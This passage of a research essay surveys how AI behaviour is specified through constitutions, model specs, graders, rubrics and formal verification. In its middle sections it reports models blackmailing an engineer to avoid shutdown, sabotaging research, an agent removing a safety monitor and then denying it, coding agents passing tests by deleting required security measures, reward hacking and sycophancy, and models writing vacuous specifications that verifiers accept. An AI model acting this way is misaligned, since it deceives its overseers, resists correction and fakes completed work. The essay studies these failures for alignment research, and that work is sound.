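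People wrote the principles and still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, but a model's judgments, rather than a person's, determined what "harmful" meant in a particular conversation. The reward model generalised from those judgments, and reinforcement learning then used the reward model without the text of the principles.

OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) keeps the text in use for longer. A model is given the relevant part of a safety specification with each request, and writes out how it applies before answering. A second model, which also has the specification, selects the best answers. The developers then remove the specification from the prompts and train the model on the selected answers and their reasoning, so that it learns to recall the rules and apply them without being shown them. The second model interprets the specification during training, and the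 trained model interprets it from memory during use.

Developers can also train a model on documents about the constitution, such as articles and stories, before it learns to hold a conversation. The model that writes these documents interprets the constitution, and the trained model interprets it again when it faces a case that the documents don't describe.

Putting the principles in the prompt instead of training the model on them takes much less effort, but it doesn't seem to work well when there are many principles. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 language models, once from the model's abstract comparisons of the values and once from its choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. Putting a model's own abstract ranking into its prompt rarely brought its choices closer to that ranking and often moved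 them further away. The paper cites an earlier study in which prompting improved the match by about 23 percent with three values but only about 4 percent with six.

A ranking may be the wrong thing to write down. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract comparisons, they did so 48.2 to 100 percent of the time. Most people would probably also say that whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the case.

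### Five models and one specification

The best evidence on hard cases is in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user who is about to present to a company's board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also made versions in which the user leans strongly towards one of the values. The main analysis covers over 300,000 of these scenarios.

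Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request, and a language model scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value divided them more, and counted 1.5 or more as high. An even split between scores of 3 and 6 would just reach that threshold. More than 70,000 scenarios showed high disagreement by this measure.

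They then tested five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and judged each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two of the three graders called it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed in 9.7 percent of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 percent of those where they disagreed least.

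Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the text. If five models give very different answers and all fail, the document may allow no acceptable answer. In one example, a request could serve legitimate research but might also carry risks that OpenAI hadn't listed. Helping may breach the safety principles, while refusing breaches the instruction to "assume best intentions".

This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because five answers don't cover every possibility. In another example, a user asks about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One answer stresses fairness and the other stresses the market, and both fail because they aren't objective. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a truly neutral answer may not exist. But an answer that set out both arguments might have passed, in which case the fault lies with the models.

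Even where the models disagreed most, at least one of the five passed in about nine scenarios out of ten. Outright contradiction in the text therefore seems fairly rare, even though the researchers designed every scenario to cause a conflict. More often, the text allows several quite different answers. For example, when a user in a dangerous area wanted to build a weapon from household items, every model refused. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, but all of these responses complied with the text. Using compliance as a reward would therefore give a model no reason to prefer the more helpful refusal.

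When the text allows several answers, something else has to determine which one a model gives. Across the high-disagreement scenarios, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these differences could come from pretraining data, alignment data or the developers' specifications. If pretraining or alignment data matters much, it is settling questions that the specification left open, perhaps without anyone having decided how they should be settled.

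### When the graders disagree

The 9.7 percent figure depends heavily on how the graders' verdicts are combined. If one grader's objection is enough to fail an answer, all five models fail in 49.4 percent of the same scenarios.

Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5 percent and o3 to 35.5 percent. Any two graders agreed about 72 percent of the time on average. Graders who objected at random, at their average rate of 40 percent, would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 percent of the time. *Fleiss' kappa*, a version of kappa for more than two graders, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

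κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

Low agreement could mean that the text is unclear or that the graders are bad at reading it. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not carelessness. In one case, a parent asked a model for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 found no false statements in it and passed it. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories was a failure of accuracy. OpenAI's text required accuracy but didn't specify whether an omission can violate that requirement.

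A different case looks more like a grader's mistake. A model explained in general terms how banks assess loans, using a made-up example, and o3 failed the answer for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Most people wouldn't regard an explanation of lending as advice. Claude 4 Sonnet passed the answer because it was plainly educational.

Testing human experts who know the document would help to tell the two explanations apart. If they agree on a case where the models split, the text is clear enough and the grader needs work, but if they split too, the text needs revision. The study reports no such comparison, so its kappa measures how reliably these three models apply the document, not how clear the document is. Either problem has the same effect for a developer who trains against a model's verdicts, because the reward depends on which grader they use.

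Disagreement between graders can at least save work. Nobody can check a long specification against every possible conversation, but a person can read the few hundred cases on which graders disagree most and clarify the sentences responsible. Zhang and colleagues recommend using their scenarios this way. Somebody still has to decide what the clarified sentences should require, which is the essential part of the work in Brooks's sense.

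### A constitution as a list of items

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, show how much detail a constitution needs before it can supply a reward directly. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Claude's constitution into a general rubric for Claude's behaviour, then reviewed and revised it several times. The final rubric has 329 items in 50 subsections, or about one item for every 60 words of the 20,000-word constitution. Each item has a definition, a scoring scale, the passage it comes from and guidance for the grader. At 100 words per item, the rubric would be about 33,000 words, longer than the constitution.

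Much of the added detail is there for the grader. Each item has to cover a single behaviour, and a higher score always has to mean more of it. Overly harsh and overly soft feedback therefore need separate items, although a human reader would understand "be tactful but honest" without them. Some items can't be scored from one answer. An answer that agrees with the user may be sincere or flattering, so the grader has to compare it with new answers to a version of the request that omits the user's opinion.

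The items still need weights, and the constitution doesn't contain any. Gaebler and colleagues had three open models rank answers in light of the constitution, then estimated separate weights from each model's rankings, using 89 of the items. Each model also scored the items.

The weights on a constitution's items decide many hard cases. In an invented example, one answer scores 8 for fulfilling a request and 3 for assisting harm, while a more cautious answer scores 4 and 0. If a point of harm cancels a point of fulfilment, the first answer wins by 5 to 4. If harm counts double, the cautious answer wins by 4 to 2, even though the items and scores are the same.

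Gaebler and colleagues showed this by changing a few weights and retraining the models. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful. Shifting weight from liberal to conservative arguments moved their answers to the right, including on topics left out of training. The retrained models differed from one another about as much as existing models from different developers do, and sometimes more. Someone who read the 329 items without the weights would therefore know little about how a model trained on them would handle a conflict.

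Writing everything out did help the researchers see that the estimated weights rewarded sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user thinks. When they penalised it, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

It is unclear how much human work the conversion took, since a model did the drafting. The experiments also applied only mild optimisation pressure. For each prompt, the researchers trained on the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set, so the model being trained had little opportunity to find new ways to exploit the grader.

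### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with documents that can't cover everything. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract between a designer and an agent. An ideal contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts never do, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting terms for unlikely ones isn't worth the effort, and courts can't verify some of the things the parties care about.

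Incomplete contracts mostly work. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this happens because law and social norms supplement the contract. The worker knows what the employer would say about a broken vase, and a court would read a duty of reasonable care into the agreement. A robot with the same reward has no such structure around it, so it takes the shortest path and hits the vase.

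If they are right, gaps in a constitution are a weak objection to it, since a longer one would have gaps too. It matters more who fills the gaps, and whether they do so as its drafters would want. The best argument that an incomplete text can reduce the burden is that its interpreter may already know much of what it leaves out. An employer doesn't have to write down the norms about vases because workers already know them, and a language model has picked up many of the same norms from its training text.

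But contracts also rely on enforcement. A court hears both sides, gives reasons that anyone can read, and sets a precedent. A model that grades answers during training may give millions of verdicts that nobody reads. It is also often less independent than a court, because it is closely related to the model it judges. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, the two were the same model.

On paper, developers keep the final say. Rozenshtein notes that Claude's constitution gives final authority to Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes", followed by businesses that build on the model and then users. This ranking settles who should win a dispute once somebody notices it, but it doesn't help in the much more common case where a model fills a gap mid-conversation and nobody at the company finds out.

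### Reasons and rules

If a constitution's writers can't foresee every case, they might do better to teach a model the reasons behind good behaviour and let it work out the rest. A worker who understands why a vase matters will also protect a laptop, which a rule against breaking vases doesn't cover.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested something close to this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started from a failure in Claude 4 models, which sometimes took drastic action in fictional scenarios where they had a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one scenario, a model can avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. The researchers used three such tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across the three.

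They first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI system did nothing wrong. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15 percent. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics and respect for rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI system in these examples behaved just as well as in the first set, but it also discussed why. Misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent.

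Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma brought misbehaviour down to about 1 percent, even though these conversations looked nothing like the tests. It took 3 million tokens (word fragments) of them to match the effect of about 85 million tokens of the scenarios written to resemble the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

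If training a model on advice about copyright disputes makes it less likely to blackmail an engineer, the people writing its constitution don't have to anticipate blackmail.

However, most of the improvement depended on the interpreter. To make the advice data, Claude drafted an answer, then reread the conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19 percent, barely better than with no training. They also had to choose which Claude model to use, and picked Sonnet 4 because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. Earlier, they had tried selecting examples with Anthropic's then-current reward model, but this worked worse than using a language model, probably because the reward model was a poor judge of such situations. So a good constitution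 wasn't enough, and people also had to find an interpreter that already had fairly good judgement.

The experiments compare good behaviour accompanied by an explanation to good behaviour without one, which is not quite a comparison of reasons with rules. No model learned from a detailed list of rules, so a thorough list with varied examples might do as well. The rewritten answers may also have been better for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

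Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at harmlessness. Højmark and colleagues saw o3 side increasingly with its grader during training aimed at capabilities. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it.

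OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it explains that its models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. The new version centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it also drops most of the old style rules.

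Style is a sensible place to start cutting, because a wrong guess does little harm and users can correct it, but deciding what counts as style takes judgement. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the cut sections included instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he doesn't regard as matters of style.

The change is also smaller than it sounds. Most of the remaining rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and some are firm limits. Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so neither a model nor a human reader can learn from them what to do in a difficult case. If he is right, OpenAI has left the hard cases to the interpreter with little guidance on how to handle them.

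OpenAI gives one fairly specific instruction for filling gaps. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns against both following instructions literally and privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their regret as a decision they have already made. This approach leaves the decision with the person whose intentions matter and takes only a moment of their attention, but it won't work when an agent is running overnight and nobody is there to answer.

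### How far the training carries

The case for relying on reasons assumes that what a model learns in one setting carries over to others. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

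Lindsey works for the same company as Kutasov and colleagues, and their views are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on scenarios resembling the tests. They think their better methods generalise well, but they found those methods by trying many versions of the training data. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are small or old by current standards, and measured success largely on a few fictional scenarios. Lindsey, writing seven months later, describes what the company has seen across its models, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. This evidence is broader, but Lindsey offers a general assessment rather than a controlled comparison.

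Even in the successful experiments, the models didn't fully generalize what they learned. Models trained on the constitution answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a test scenario when the AI in it wasn't named Claude. It had apparently learned some of its good conduct as facts about a character called Claude, and didn't always act as that character.

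OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, and it is testing other ways to teach the values in it. According to Constantin, a week before publishing the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. No plausible reading of a principle about honesty and transparency allows that, so a clearer text wouldn't have helped.

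Developers have to check how a model applies its constitution in situations unlike those it trained on, and keep checking as models change. Written reasoning has made this easier, because a person can see which principle the model considered and how the model interpreted it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. If that trend continues, developers will increasingly need specialists who can examine a model's internal activity to find out how it interpreted a principle.

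## When can a test or formal specification stand in for intent?

A constitution needs an interpreter, which developers then have to check, but some specifications are exact enough for a computer to apply directly. A *test* runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A *formal specification* states, in a mathematical language, what must hold for every input it covers. If people can write what they want in either form, a few lines may be enough to check a large amount of work.

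### A short statement and a long proof

Mathematics is where a formal specification can best stand in for intent. With a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq, someone writes a statement, and a person or a model then supplies a proof. The checker's core, the *kernel*, accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules, and the last step is the stated theorem.

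An even number is twice some whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n. A proof that their sum is even gives m + n as the number whose double is the sum. The kernel checks that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which follows from the distributive law. If the proof gave m × n instead, the kernel would reject it because the two sides wouldn't match.

The prover can therefore be quite unreliable. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects a hallucinated step and the model tries again. Optimisation pressure is also much less dangerous here than with a reward model. A model trained to get its proofs accepted has to prove the statement, unless it finds a bug in the kernel or adds an *axiom*. The Ethereum Foundation explains that the kernel accepts axioms without proof, but Lean can list the axioms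 a theorem depends on, so an added one is easy to catch.

A theorem's statement can be far shorter than its proof because it only has to specify what is true, not why. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems to establish it. To know what was proved, a reader needs only the theorem's one-sentence statement and the definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers.

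A short statement may need a very long proof, and no computable formula can set an upper limit on the length. If one could, a computer could find out whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide provability for every statement of ordinary arithmetic.

Fermat's Last Theorem is also unusual because the statement isn't a proxy. Mathematicians wanted to know whether that exact sentence was true.

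### No crashes in 123 libraries

Software is harder because people rarely want a program for the sake of a theorem about it. Still, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the verification company Theorem.

The project started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each has a *harness*, a small program that passes the input to the library. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a system that compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. The system combines this program with formal descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a process, and with the property that the program never crashes. The result is a statement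 that the fuzz test always passes, and nobody writes any part of the statement by hand. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq for Rocq's kernel to check.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the no-crash proofs cover 239 harnesses and inputs under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could never cover them all. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions.

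People supplied parts of the specification, but each part was either reusable or already existed. Developers had already written the harnesses for testing. The descriptions of the processor and of Linux can be reused for every library, and so can the requirement that a program not crash, which nearly everybody shares. By comparison, seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, needed years of expert work on its specification (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*).

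Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, write that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. People had to do this work before, too, and it is now a larger share of a smaller total rather than work relocated from elsewhere.

*Pre-QED* points out, however, that each harness covers only one way of using a library, so the proof can hold while the library still has bugs. For example, if a harness opens an archive, lists its files and closes it, the proof doesn't rule out a crash that happens only when a program closes the archive twice. *Pre-QED* proposes harnesses that model every legal use, but then somebody has to decide which uses are legal.

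Not crashing is a small part of what people want from software. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would pass a test that only checks for crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break the implicit rules for how software should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, and a proof that the program never crashes doesn't rule them out.

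Occasionally an existing program can supply the missing rules. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes Rocq code and generates the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. Nobody has to explain what the code is for, because the goal is to preserve its behaviour, which means a faithful translation also preserves any mistakes.

### When the description and the tests disagree

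Most programming tasks come with a description in ordinary language and a set of tests. Either may be wrong, and coding agents that can't satisfy both often cheat. In one case, an agent passed a faulty test by removing a security measure that the description required.

Biyani and Dvijotham (*SpecGuard*, 2026) try to prove, before an agent starts work, that such a conflict exists. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source Python projects, and altered a test in each so that it contradicted the description. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean specification of the intended behaviour. Another translates the tests into Lean. A third writes a *connector*, which feeds the tested inputs to the specification and compares the results with those the tests require.

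One task's description requires four-digit years, so the year 1 should appear as 0001, but the altered test requires 001. The specification is a few lines that pad a number with zeros. Lean computes 0001 from it, and the kernel confirms that no program can satisfy both the specification and the test.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in all three roles, SpecGuard certified a conflict in 51.1 percent of the tasks and found another 5.9 percent by running the specification without a complete proof. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1 percent and was inconclusive in the rest. When the researchers asked the same model directly for a verdict and took the majority of five answers, it missed the conflict in 39.8 percent. But it raised false alarms on only 2.3 percent of the unaltered tasks, compared with 6.0 percent for SpecGuard.

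False alarms matter if real conflicts are rare. Suppose 100 tasks in 10,000 are conflicted. At these rates, SpecGuard would flag 57 of them along with 594 sound tasks. Fewer than one flag in ten would be right, and somebody would have to sort the correct flags from the false alarms.

How often the system could formalise the disputed requirement depended partly on whether the description contained it. In 251 tasks (72 percent), the altered test concerned something the description specified, and Sol produced certificates in 55.0 percent of runs. In 51 tasks (15 percent), the description didn't settle the matter. One such task was about stacking empty matrices, but the altered test changed a number in a matrix multiplication. "Inconclusive" is the right answer for these tasks, and the system gave it in 56.9 percent of runs.

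More strangely, it issued certificates in 32.0 percent of them. The model presumably filled the gap from the existing code or general knowledge. That may well have been a good guess, but the kernel can't check whether the person who wrote the description would agree with it.

The kind of behaviour also mattered. When the result depended only on explicit inputs, Sol certified 63.4 percent of runs. When it depended on data stored in the project, the rate fell to 25.0 percent, and 27.4 percent of the verdicts were wrong. Sol certified only 17.8 percent of runs on tasks with heavy algorithms, but just 2.2 percent of those verdicts were wrong, so complexity mostly led to no verdict rather than a wrong one.

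Biyani and Dvijotham audited 99 wrong verdicts from runs with four models. They traced 69 percent to the connector, 20 percent to the specification, 8 percent to the translation of the tests, and none to Lean's proof checking. The agents deliberately work apart, because an agent that saw a faulty test while writing the specification might copy the fault. This separation makes the connector the weak point, since the agents describe the same behaviour in different terms and the connector has to match them without a formal definition of what counts as a match. When the researchers also supplied the original tests, which showed exactly what was in dispute, Sol's certification rate rose to 67.0 percent.

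The system found nine of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, missed one and was inconclusive on twelve. It costs about $0.26 per task with Sol, so it may still be worth running, but a developer can't assume there is no conflict just because the system doesn't report one.

### Rules that leave out the request

Another approach is to specify what an agent must not do. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the usual reward for completing a task and adds a penalty whenever a simple program detects a forbidden action, such as changing a file before reading it. It also rewards actions that the rules require, such as checking a precondition.

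Penalizing violations during training works well for rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds. On artificial system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on the outcome broke such rules in nearly every attempt. Adding the penalties cut violations almost to zero, and success stayed high. In a benchmark of real shell commands, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, although the small model rarely completed a task with or without the penalties.

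Sometimes the rules take hardly any work to write. On one set of file tasks, Li and Shi replaced all their hand-written rules with three general ones, based on labels that marked each tool as observing, changing, checking or finishing something, and training was almost as efficient. The labels already existed in the tools' descriptions, so this looks like a real reduction in the specification burden.

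In airline customer service, by contrast, the agent has to make the change that a particular customer wants, within the airline's policy. General rules about checking before acting made the agent useless, because the surest way to follow them was to do nothing. Rules drawn from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, removed this problem. So did rules about content, such as not modifying a basic-economy ticket. But neither kind beat training on the outcome alone. Over 20 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the content rules.

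These figures come from short training runs of a small model, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the explanation is convincing. If a customer needs to get home for a funeral, the rules may allow moving them to either an earlier flight or a cheaper one. A rule about what is allowed can't determine which change is right. A rule that did so would have to include the customer's request. The outcome reward includes it because somebody recorded the right result for each task.

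Li and Shi also had the model judge its own attempts. Its judgements predicted failures that broke no rule better than the content rules did, scoring 0.63 against 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both misses and false alarms. But when they trained the model on these judgements, its reward fell to zero. As with learned reward models and graders, the judgements were useful for detecting failures but not for training.

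### Specifications that everything satisfies

A specification can pass every formal check and still require nothing. In an example Tolmach and Klaus give from the benchmark FaithformBench, a model had to formalise the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The statement obeys all the rules of formal notation, which Dijkstra hoped would exclude nonsense.

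In a similar case from SpecGuard, an altered test required an error that the description did not. The specification could not represent an error, so the connector returned "fail" regardless of what the test required. The verdict was right and the proof was valid, but the theorem was unrelated to the test.

Training can teach models to write empty specifications. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier checks that a program satisfies its specification. Every program satisfies "ensures true", which promises nothing about the program's output. Every program also passes with "requires false", because no input can meet that condition.

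Less obvious cases are more troublesome. Suppose a program returns the largest number in a list, and its specification requires a result at least as large as every number in the list. The verifier accepts the program, but the specification would also allow a result of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

To detect such gaps, Huang and colleagues run the program on sample inputs and then change the outputs. A good specification should reject the altered input-output pairs. In their example, the weak specification applies only to non-empty lists and rejects one of four altered pairs. Adding the requirement that the result be in the list raises this to three. The specification still accepts the last pair, which gives 99 as the answer for an empty list, because it doesn't yet cover empty lists.

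The reward adds 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it passes the verifier, and up to 0.50 for the share of altered pairs it rejects. Without safeguards, "ensures true" would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to such trivial specifications. They also give zero to any answer that changes the program or tells the verifier to assume something without proof.

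On new programs, the largest model's rejection rate rose from 18.2 to 24.3 percent, which is still low but higher than GPT-5.1's 19.6 percent. Both the verifier and the altered pairs were necessary. When the researchers stopped rewarding a smaller model for passing the verifier, it rejected more altered pairs but passed the verifier less often than before reinforcement learning, because it wrote specifications that it couldn't show the program satisfied.

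Building over 58,000 altered pairs cost about $250, so this protection is cheap. But the score measures how closely a specification describes the program, not how well it captures what anyone wanted. If the program returned the smallest number by mistake, a specification would have to require the smallest number to get a perfect score.

### Who can check a specification

Somebody therefore has to read the specification and decide whether it matches the intended objective. This takes more than knowing the notation. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to judge whether specifications for an agent in a simple simulated game of capture the flag would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. Their average accuracy was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve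 what they read, so they did worse on faulty specifications than on sound ones. Those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

One study of one notation can't show that every specification is this hard to read, and better presentation might help. But the tendency to approve specifications is worrying, because a reviewer's main job is to catch faulty ones.

Experts also make mistakes in specifications. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm in a dispute with the verification company Cryspen, reports that Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM, an American encryption standard, computes a different function from the published one. By the firm's account, which is only one side of the dispute, the error had been there since the first version in August 2024. The proof that the code matches the specification was marked as assumed, and completing it would only have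 checked the code against the wrong function.

Language models can write some specifications. On 187 small competition-style problems, Biyani and Dvijotham proved 180 of their system's specifications equivalent to human-written ones. Models do less well on harder material. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5 percent of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. In another study they cite, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures in generated specifications.

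For SpecGuard, a reader with over two years of professional Lean experience checked 60 of the certificates and found 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. All 30 from Claude models were faithful, so this part of the work may shrink as models improve. The effort of checking a specification also depends on its length. Anyone can learn to read the few lines that pad a year with zeros. In another task, an altered test changed the seconds in a date from 37 to 38, and the specification that exposed the change was a 192-line date parser. Checking that parser takes an expert far longer than noticing that the test is off by one second.
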